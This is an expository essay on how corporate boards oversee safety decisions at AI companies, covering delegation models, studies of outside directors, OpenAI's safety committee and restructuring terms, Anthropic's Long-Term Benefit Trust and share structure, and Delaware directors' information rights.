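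The best minimum level of caution equals the bias, so at b = 0.3 management may not choose caution below 0.3. Management would like to go lower whenever the risk is below 2b, here 0.6. The average risk in that range is b, so the minimum is right on average, though too strict for models with risk below b and too lax for those above it. The board's average loss is (2b)²/12 in that range and b² at higher risks. Weighted by the probability of each, the total is b² − 4b³/3.

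The preset minimum works best because it gives management nothing to gain by being vague. If a board decides after hearing the evidence, management blurs the evidence because the board will use it against management's wishes. A board that fixes its minimum beforehand benefits from management's knowledge above that minimum and doesn't depend on what management says below it. But at b = 0.05, this is barely better than full delegation, since nearly all the gain comes from letting management decide. The minimum is worth having mainly when the disagreement is large.

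The board also has to keep to the arrangement. Suppose b = 0.05 and management chooses caution of 0.55. The directors can work out that the risk is 0.60 and will be tempted to raise the caution to match. If they do, management will expect it next time and go back to giving vague reports. So the directors have to leave alone a decision they know is slightly wrong, which conscientious people find hard. Management must keep to the arrangement too, by not lowering the preset minimum when that would be convenient.

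The OpenAI board's power to reverse a release decision is closer to a veto, and Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The likely reason is that a manager who expects a veto proposes whatever the board will barely accept, and the board then learns less about the risk from the proposal. Taking vetoes away from AI company boards on this ground would be rash, because a launch worth billions of dollars, with a competitor weeks behind, may well create such an extreme conflict. But a board that keeps a veto should expect management to adapt its proposals to that veto.

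### How much depends on the assumptions

The loss of 0.09 from full delegation applies only if management can go below the bottom of the scale, for instance by removing safeguards that even a harmless model would have. If it cannot, the loss at b = 0.3 falls to 0.072, and full delegation is then better than deciding on the report. The preset minimum still has the lowest loss, at 0.054.

A more serious difficulty is that real directors don't know the bias b. Suppose they fear a bias of 0.3 and set the minimum at 0.3, but the true bias is only 0.05. They lose about 0.011, more than four times what they would have lost by trusting management. If they make the opposite mistake and set the minimum at 0.05 when the bias is 0.3, they lose 0.068, which is more than they would lose with the best minimum but less than with no minimum. Since directors can lose by either overestimating or underestimating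 the bias, it's worth some effort to find out how large it is. The best evidence is probably past cases where a director could check management's account.

Squared losses also describe a catastrophe poorly. They treat needless delay and needless danger as equally bad, whereas a disaster may be many times worse than a late launch and impossible to reverse. Heavier losses from danger would justify a higher minimum. A single minimum also raises caution only for the safer models. In the example, a model with a risk of 0.95 gets caution of 0.65 when b = 0.3, with or without the minimum. Requiring more safeguards as measured capabilities rise could fix this, but only if someone other than management can check the measurements.

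Many safety decisions are also yes or no. Suppose the directors want to release any model with a risk below 0.50, while management would release any model with a risk below 0.55. If management tells them only "we recommend release", the directors know that the risk is between 0 and 0.55, with an average of 0.275. That is below their own limit, so they agree. Their vote may look like oversight, but the result is the same as if they had let management decide.

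Suppose instead that an outside evaluator gives directors their own estimate of the risk, which is right on average but typically off by s. The average squared error is s² if the board decides using that estimate and b² if management decides. So the board should decide for itself when its typical error, s, is smaller than management's bias, b. If b = 0.05, an outside director will usually fail this test on a technical question. If b = 0.3, almost anyone will pass, because even someone who knows nothing and picks the middle of the scale is typically off by only 0.29.

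Roughly, then, outside directors should still decide when management's preferred answer would hardly change with the facts, or when the directors can judge the matter nearly as well as management can. Replacing the chief executive meets the first condition, since very few chief executives would recommend their own dismissal, whatever they had done. Writing a safety rule often meets the second. Judging a borderline result on a cyber evaluation usually meets neither, so a board does better to set the limits beforehand.

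The simple version also assumes that management knows the risk. At an AI company, nobody knows it until someone runs the tests, and management chooses which tests to run. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, published in the *American Economic Review*, analyses an expert who decides what to learn. An expert who also makes the decision learns which action suits him best and takes it. If he has to persuade someone else, that person discounts advice based on what suits the expert, and under some conditions this leads him to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. This is an argument against delegation, because a team that must convince a sceptical committee has a reason to test for the dangers the committee cares about, whereas a team that decides alone can put off an awkward test until after launch, or never run it.

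Management also can't always say whatever it likes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that one branch of the theory assumes the informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Under that assumption, if management has a test result and won't show it, the board should assume that the result is bad, so a management with a merely mediocre result has a reason to show it. This works only if directors know that the test took place, so a board can deal with selective reporting much more easily if it has a full list of the tests, even without the results.

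An intermediary can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, the senior official's filtering can improve the information that reaches the minister, and over some range of disagreement the minister does better by listening to him than by delegating. The equivalent in an AI company would be a safety team that is more cautious than the board and passes information from product managers to the directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is unlikely to be much more cautious than the board, since the company's leadership appoints its members.

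### Why a strict board hears less

A chief executive has another reason to keep things from directors: they use the same information to advise him and to judge him. If he tells them that a training run has gone badly, they may help him fix it, but they may also conclude that he isn't good at his job. The stricter the board, the greater that risk, and the less he tells them. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira therefore concluded in 2007 that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management, because it hears more and advises better.

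*Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) presents a later model in which a chief executive's ownership stake and his private benefits (whatever he personally enjoys from running the company his own way) have opposite effects on his willingness to share information. Presumably the stake makes him more open, since he gains when good advice raises the company's value. This should hold for commercial problems, but it may not hold for a fact that could delay a valuable AI model, because a large stake then gives him one more reason to say nothing.

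The case for a friendly board looks weak when the subject is AI safety. In the theory, management shares information because it wants the board's advice. Few outside directors can advise a frontier lab on how to contain a model, so management has little to gain from sharing information with them. A friendly board would then lose its independence and learn very little. The case is better for a director with technical skill, whom staff might consult willingly, but that director has to consider how staff will react to seeing their adviser vote to remove their boss. Compulsory reporting removes some of this tension because the board's access to information no longer depends on management's goodwill.

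### What studies of ordinary companies found

It is hard to measure whether outside directors help, because companies in trouble often appoint more of them, which would make outsiders look harmful in a simple comparison. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by using American rules from 2002 and 2003 that forced some companies to appoint more outsiders, while others already complied. They found that added outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get.

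An earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), describes the method, though the final figures may differ. It covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. The researchers estimated how hard it was to get information about a company from how many stock analysts followed it, how wrong their earnings forecasts were and how much they disagreed. On average, extra outsiders made no difference. But where information was hard to get, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors (a fairly typical difference between companies) went with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower and a market valuation, relative to assets, 17.8% lower. Where information was easy to get, the same increase went with a return 1.6 points higher and a valuation 11% higher.

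These effects are large, but other studies of the same reforms make them harder to interpret. Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* studied American companies from 1998 to 2009 and found that those forced to become more independent had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth afterwards. Wintoki and Xi's *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (2019) found that companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social ties to management. If many of the new outsiders were friends of the chief executive, we can learn less from the reforms about what truly independent directors can do.

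For AI companies, the direction of the result from Duchin and colleagues is more useful than its size. Fifty analysts can agree about a company's next-quarter earnings even if no outsider can assess its model. The studies also measure financial performance, so a board that rightly delayed a dangerous model might look like a failure in the data. The findings that probably do apply to AI companies are that poorly informed outsiders can make decisions worse and that adding more of them does not solve the problem. The difficulty of getting information also varies between decisions within one company, and is much lower for a question about the chief executive's honesty than for a cyber evaluation.

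Other evidence suggests that outside directors know more than critics expect. Directors must report when they trade their own company's shares, so researchers can see whether they trade like people with inside knowledge. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) compared trades by executives and independent directors of the same American companies from 1986 to 2003. Over the 180 trading days after a purchase, executives' shares beat the market by 12.10%. Independent directors' shares beat it by about 10%, which is 2.12 percentage points less. This suggests that independent directors know most of what executives know.

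The gap disappeared in the companies with the best governance and was widest in those with the worst, where executives beat the market by 21%. Independent directors on the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, earned an extra 1.89 points. Perhaps committee work teaches them things that ordinary board meetings don't, but companies may also put their best-informed directors on that committee. The study covers only directors who trade, and about half of them did so in any given year.

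A director can trade well knowing only whether the shares are cheap. Many directors have spent their careers judging that, and the market later shows whether they were right. Few have spent time judging whether a model might help someone build a weapon, and they may get no feedback until one does. So the study gives some reason to think that directors of AI companies know how the business is doing, but little reason to think they know how dangerous its models are. Ravina and Sapienza also found that independent directors who sold shares shortly before bad news did better than the market. Those directors probably knew that trouble was coming, but the data record only that they sold.

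Board minutes show what happens in the boardroom, which trading records cannot. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Management presented the board with a single option on 99% of the issues it discussed. Boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time, asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, so the paper calls them active monitors.

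For their 2011 working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the uncensored minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year at each company. They coded 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, including whether the board followed management's proposal, asked for more or saw an alternative. The minutes leave out phone calls and private conversations, so a chief executive may have dropped some proposals after a director objected in private. The low rate of disagreement could therefore reflect timid boards or managers who have learned to avoid proposals their boards would oppose. In at least two cases, a board clearly forced out its chief executive, which nobody could have known from public information.

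NBER, the American research organisation that issued the working paper, cautions in a 2012 summary that the sample is small and comes from one country. Governments appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and had no financial stake in the results. AI company directors differ in most of these respects, and their companies move much faster, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

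Directors of AI companies are probably also shown only one option, because any management prepares board papers this way. By the time a release reaches the directors, staff have usually compared the alternatives and dropped all but one. The directors see "release with these safeguards" but not the option of testing for another month, or what that month would cost. They can ask about it, and the question has more force at an AI company than at an Israeli utility. A committee that doesn't know enough to refuse a release can still delay it by asking for what is missing, as Kolter's committee has done.

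## Setting the board's powers over safety decisions

A committee's request for missing evidence delays a release only if management has to wait for the answer. That depends on the company's charter, its contracts and who holds the votes, all of which vary widely among AI developers. OpenAI lets a committee of its nonprofit parent halt a release. Anthropic lets trustees who own no shares choose most of its directors. The founders who control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX can replace directors they disagree with.

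These designs can differ in who holds the power, which acts it covers, who can override it and what happens when directors do nothing. If a release needs the directors' approval, it can't go ahead until they give it. If they can only reverse a release that the chief executive has already approved, it goes ahead unless they act in time, and part-time directors often won't.

### OpenAI's committee before the restructuring

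When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, outside directors were a minority on it. OpenAI's announcement listed three outside directors, Altman and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science. Paul Nakasone joined in June, making four outside directors out of ten members. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Including the people who knew those processes made sense for a working group, but the committee was poorly suited to checking management because management held most of the seats.

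As a result of the review, only outside directors sat on the committee from September, and it could delay a launch, "along with the full board", until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI also promised a new framework for model launches that the committee would approve. By 2026 the wording was weaker, at least for the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Management presents the committee with material updates to that framework "for oversight", which gives the committee less power than approval would. The two frameworks may not be the same document, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily broken a promise.

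The board gave the committee its powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes as non-public. A board can normally undo its own resolutions, so at this stage the committee kept its independence only as long as the other directors wanted it to.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring gave two state attorneys general an opportunity to make the committee harder to weaken. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed to let the for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general objected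 to losing the nonprofit's oversight. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and it made similar commitments to Delaware.

Under one clause, the charter of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would therefore break the charter. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation instead weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

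In practice, directors can restate most commercial reasons in terms of the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits everyone. For example, they could say that without the revenue OpenAI would fall behind a less careful competitor, and they might be right. So the clause probably won't stop a determined director from voting for a release. But it does protect a director who wants to refuse, since shareholders can't accuse them of neglecting profit. The clause also leaves room for argument about what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the clause doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

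Another clause requires the Foundation and the for-profit company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This appears stronger than the procedure in the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. If staff finish their safety report on a Friday and the committee can't meet before a planned Monday launch, an approval right would delay the launch, whereas the chief executive could go ahead with it under the *Preparedness Framework*.

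It isn't clear which of these OpenAI's committee has. "Effective" might mean that the committee must formally consent to each release, or only that management would not in practice release a model over its objection. The contract also has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know exactly what that practice was. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish the text. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the sentence that defines the approval right, which seems unlikely to reveal anything confidential.

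The clearest clause lets the committee require safeguards, including a halt to the release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Without this clause, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed. The clause also lets the committee act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds, or when the rules are incomplete, as they were for Astra when it reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability.

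These powers cover some of the six safety decisions more clearly than others. They plainly cover a release. They probably cover training runs and internal use, since the committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and management could argue that stopping a training run goes further. The memorandum doesn't give the committee an express role in disclosing incidents, and the committee can't dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, who oversee its management.

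The memorandum also requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not on the for-profit one. Finally, it makes the arrangement harder to undo by requiring the Foundation to tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the for-profit company's mission or a material reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court decides disputes. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Because the Foundation has to give notice but doesn't need consent, an attorney general who disliked a change would still have to negotiate or sue.

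### Who could overrule the committee

Critics focused on the overlap between the two boards, which shared every member except Kolter. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, argued that this seriously undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. To dismiss the company's whole board, the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from it.

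Todor Markov, another former employee, replied that the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors have a fiduciary duty to serve the mission loyally and carefully, which the attorneys general can enforce in court. He is right about the law, but enforcement is likely to come late, and it can't recall a model that is already on the market. An attorney general would have to learn about a bad decision and then persuade a court that the directors had been disloyal or careless, not merely wrong about an ambiguous test. That might work if an email showed the committee approving a model for the money, but probably not in a borderline case.

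A better reply to Hedley on safety decisions is that the mission-only rule binds directors in both roles, even if the same people sit on both boards. A director who halts a release as a committee member therefore has no conflicting legal duty as a director of the company. The overlap does more damage where the rule doesn't apply, such as in a disagreement over lobbying or fundraising. It also means that nearly everyone who might restrain the committee's critics on the for-profit board is on that board too, with the same colleagues and chief executive.

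Delaware and California both wanted slightly more separation between the boards by late October 2026. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the for-profit board. A new director such as Paul Christiano could meet that condition. California asked for "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means serving in October 2025, a new appointment wouldn't be enough, and an existing director would have to leave the for-profit board. Even then, all but two of the Foundation's directors would also sit on the for-profit board.

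The for-profit company's investors also have some power, because they can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that they could use this against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. That would be difficult if the Foundation opposed the removal. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if each share carries one vote, about 90% of the other votes would have to support the removal. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's, so no removal could have succeeded against the Foundation without Microsoft's votes. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so investors couldn't choose a replacement for anyone they removed.

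The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the committee's decisions. The effect is probably small, because the shares would go to the Foundation's charitable work and not to committee members.

A simpler way to overrule the committee would be to change who sits on it. OpenAI must tell California about changes to the committee's authority, but apart from the condition on the chair, the memorandum doesn't require the same for changes to the committee's membership. Delaware secured notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover removing committee members. California might not learn of removals at its regular meetings, because the Foundation directors who must be available twice a year sit on the Mission & Strategy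 Committee, not the safety committee. Requiring OpenAI to report any removal from the safety committee, with the reason, would place almost no burden on the company.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the directors who vote on models but, with one known exception, don't vote on models themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority.

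Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two soon left. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he ran, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic says existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with the company", which pays them for their time but gives them no equity. In July 2026 the trustees added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). He joined Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. His appointment brought the Trust to four trustees, one fewer than it was designed to have.

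Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made their name in it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description is fair, but it may matter less than it seems, because trustees don't need a machine learning degree to judge whether a director is honest and stubborn enough. It would matter more if they had to judge the models themselves.

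Besides its votes, the Trust has a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. It can then object or replace directors, but the right to notice doesn't let it block an action. The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions. Under the company's 2023 announcement in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety framework, required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. The trustees usually aren't closely involved with models, except that Anthropic needs their approval, as well as the board's, for a release it justifies partly by low added risk.

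The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to remove him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. This might take weeks, mostly to find serious people willing to join a board for that purpose. The process could address a slow decline in the company's honesty, but it would be too slow to stop a dangerous release planned within days, unless the existing directors already agreed with the trustees.

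### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed two days before trading began (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Any four founders can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

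This ordinarily puts the Trust in a stronger position than the founders, because the founders' share can't elect a majority of the board. But if the Trust fills four of seven seats, losing one would end its majority, and thezvi describes one of its seats as "trickier" than the others.

By thezvi's reading, the founders can also overrule the Trust if employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. This would give Anthropic's staff a formal way to do something similar to what OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when they reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave.

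There is a reasonable case for such an override. Trustees can make mistakes, and the people who work on the models may know better than four outsiders whether the trustees have misread the evidence. A vote is also a more orderly way to settle a conflict than resignations. Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges reduces the voting weight of employees who personally want the highest share price.

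But the people who hold the override have close ties to management, and some are managers themselves. The founders also have a large financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, worth about $18 billion at the midpoint of the prospectus price range. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth more than $3 billion. Employees may also side with a chief executive they know against trustees they have never met.

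The founders' control can end. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The Trust would then keep its majority without that override. All seven founders are still at the company, so this could take decades, and the most dangerous decisions may come much sooner.

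### Is the Trust powerless?

People began to doubt the Trust soon after it was created. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic's own announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gave one reason for doubt. It disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but didn't specify how large those supermajorities had to be. A critic could reasonably conclude that the Trust would keep its powers only until it used them in a way investors disliked.

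Anthropic defended the provision as a "failsafe" for an experiment. New legal structures are rarely right on the first try, and a trust that nobody could amend might do lasting harm if its trustees were foolish or absent. The required majorities were to rise as the Trust gained seats, so the override would become harder to use as the stakes grew. This is a good argument for having some override, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the thresholds out of the announcement, since outsiders needed them to judge the provision.

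Some of the doubts have weakened since. The Trust was supposed to get a board majority within four years, and it did. Its appointees are also in a position to challenge management. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The stock market listing also gives Anthropic a stronger reason to describe the Trust's limits accurately than it had when the only description was a blog post, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus.

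The Trust's control of the board was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also let a manager help select directors, at least for the seats the Trust doesn't control. Because of that control, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

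The hardest case to interpret is the framework change of February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that critics still held this against the company on the day it went public. If Anthropic followed its 2023 procedure, it consulted the trustees first, and they either agreed or objected without effect. Agreement wouldn't prove they were weak, since they may have thought a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors carried on. But the episode isn't evidence that the Trust restrains the company. Outsiders can say only that the Trust has real power over who governs Anthropic and hasn't visibly used it to block anything.

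### Directors under a controlling founder

Independent directors have the least formal protection at companies where one or two founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet in the same way. The Straits Times noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the general votes, but they have to agree among themselves and can't elect most of the board.

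A controlling founder can outvote the other shareholders, but each director has one vote on the board, so an independent majority can refuse to approve a release even if the founder owns every voting share. The founder can then replace those directors at the next annual meeting, or earlier if the company's rules allow it, so a refusal may hold for weeks or months. That could be long enough for another round of tests, though the directors should expect to lose their seats for it. More likely, they will never get to make the choice. Zuckerberg and Musk run the companies they control, and no general rule of company law requires a chief executive to ask the board to approve a model release.

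Independent directors who are outvoted or bypassed can still have their objection and their reasons recorded in the minutes, which a court may later read. They can also ask for a review by a committee with its own lawyers. In the United States, a majority of a public company's directors must sign its annual report, so a director who thinks the report hides a serious safety risk can refuse to sign. A director can also resign. If the resignation follows a disagreement, known to the company's executives, over its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose this within four business days.

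None of this can stop a controlling founder who has made up his mind. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. For years, it had resisted shareholders who raised such concerns at its annual meetings. Directors may have had more influence in private than these shareholders did. But the case suggests that a controlling founder can hold out against criticism for a long time, until an outside authority makes doing so expensive.

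Delaware law, which governs Meta and Alphabet, gives independent directors more influence over deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Approval by a committee of independent directors helps protect such a deal from lawsuits, so a founder who controls the company has to bargain with them for it. A decision to release a model usually isn't such a deal. Founders might have a reason to seek independent approval for safety decisions if the law made it equally valuable there, for example by having courts consider it when assessing damages.

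Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has the same problem with its parent company. Its managers spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet's outside directors oversee the laboratory along with search, advertising and cloud computing. OpenAI Group also has a controlling parent, but that parent is a charity with a safety committee. A parent's control can strengthen or weaken safety oversight, depending on the parent's purpose and whether its directors have time to consider safety.

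Founder control can help safety. A founder who wants to delay a launch can ignore investors who would punish an ordinary chief executive for it, and Anthropic makes roughly this case for its own founders in its prospectus. But this protection depends on the founder's judgment, and independent directors are supposed to be there for when that judgment fails.

### What outside rules ask of boards

Codes and accords could in principle give directors powers that a founder can't take back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to doing this. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should assign oversight of systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and provide the people, money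 and information needed for the work. They should also have a senior manager who monitors those risks and isn't responsible for the business activities that create them.

The code covers oversight of the company's processes but doesn't give directors a right to approve releases. A committee could probably satisfy it by reviewing a risk report twice a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, whose founder can outvote all its other shareholders, refused to sign. Signing might have given its directors a defined task. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

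The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more American signatories, including Meta. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. A commitment to have a committee is also easy to meet. OpenAI had one in May 2024, but its chief executive was a member and it could only give advice. A useful accord would bar management from the committee and prevent a release until the committee had decided on it.

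The table shows who can do what under each arrangement. The "publicity" entries describe what outsiders can learn about the power or its use.

| Arrangement | Power | Trigger | Override | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Approve safety-related actions, require safeguards, halt a release | A safety concern, even if the model is within the thresholds | The Foundation's board can change the members; attorneys general can go to court | The memorandum is public, but it doesn't require publication of the contract or of a refusal |
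| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors, give advice, approve one type of release | A vacancy, lost confidence in a director, or a release justified by low added risk | Founders and employees acting together | The prospectus describes the structure; advice can stay private |
| Independent directors under a controlling founder | Vote, record objections, request a review, resign | The matter reaches the board | The founder can replace them | The company must disclose a resignation over a known disagreement |
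| EU code of practice | Oversee how the company manages systemic risk | The company signs the code | The company can decline to sign, but the AI Act still applies | The code is public; detailed risk reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | Set up a board committee alongside internal controls and an external auditor | The company signs the accord | The company can ignore it without legal penalty | The accord is public |

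## Getting the facts from management

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its members first have to find out that something is wrong, and most of what they hear comes from management. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets their directors inspect company records and rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them. It also requires them to try to set up a system for hearing about the company's central risks.

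### The right to inspect records

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and other records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director of an AI company could use this right to read the full results of a cyber evaluation instead of management's summary. Shareholders have a weaker right, and since 2025 the court can usually give them only the formal documents on a fixed list, such as minutes and the papers a board received.

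Laster (2013) ruled in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* that a company cannot choose which directors get information, including legal advice given to the board during a director's term. Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, had asked about possible deals and been told that none were under way. On 29 March 2013 he learned that the board would vote the next day on a large transaction with investors controlled by another director. The other directors approved it without his vote. He sued, and the company refused to show him its lawyers' advice to the board.

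A director can still lose access to legal advice in three situations. The first is when the director agreed in advance to give it up. The second is when the board openly sets up a committee without that director, which can keep its own lawyers' advice private. The third is when the director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director can't reasonably regard the board's lawyers as his own. Laster counted Kalisman as an adversary only from the day of the vote, because until then the other directors had hidden what they were doing. Without concrete evidence, the company's fear that he would misuse the information was not enough to deny him access.

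A director who opposes a model release should still be able to read the test results, because they aren't legal advice. But if lawyers run the investigation into an incident, much of what they write may be privileged, and a director in open conflict with the board could lose access to it. This limit on access can also help independent directors. Mondaq's *Information Rights of Conflicted Director* describes a dispute at an entertainment company in which directors tied to the controlling shareholder wanted privileged papers and a special committee objected. The court accepted that such a conflict can limit a director's information rights. At a company like Meta, independent directors might use a special committee to get legal advice that the founder's allies could not read.

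Management can't withhold information from a director on its own authority. The company behind WeWork refused to give privileged documents to a committee of its directors, arguing that the committee had become its adversary, according to the National Law Review. Chancellor Bouchard ruled that management had no power to make that decision alone. So a chief executive who learns that directors are preparing to dismiss him should not be able to order the legal department to stop answering them.

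Enforcing a director's right to see company documents may take too long for a release decision. Laster ruled 18 days after the Morgans vote, and his ruling decided only which documents Kalisman could see. JD Supra reports from another case that only current directors have this right, so a director loses it on leaving the board. A director also has to suspect that a record exists before asking for it.

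Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, probably can't use section 220(d) to get the company's test results, because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, not of OpenAI Group, which develops and tests the models. As shareholders, the Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees aren't directors, have only the weaker right to formal documents. Kolter and the trustees therefore depend mostly on their agreements with the companies for information.

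### Relying on officers and experts

Outside directors can't check everything personally, and the law doesn't expect them to. Subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A director may accept the word of the head of cyber testing on a cyber evaluation, but it would be much harder to defend relying on an accounting firm's view of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

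The law protects directors who rely on management's reports only if they do so in good faith, so a director with strong reason to think a report is wrong isn't protected. But the law can protect directors even when they are badly informed. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, so the law would probably have protected the three outside directors for relying on his memo, although he had checked little of it. The rule may even discourage questions, because a director who asks one might learn something that makes further reliance unreasonable. It doesn't protect directors who received no report.

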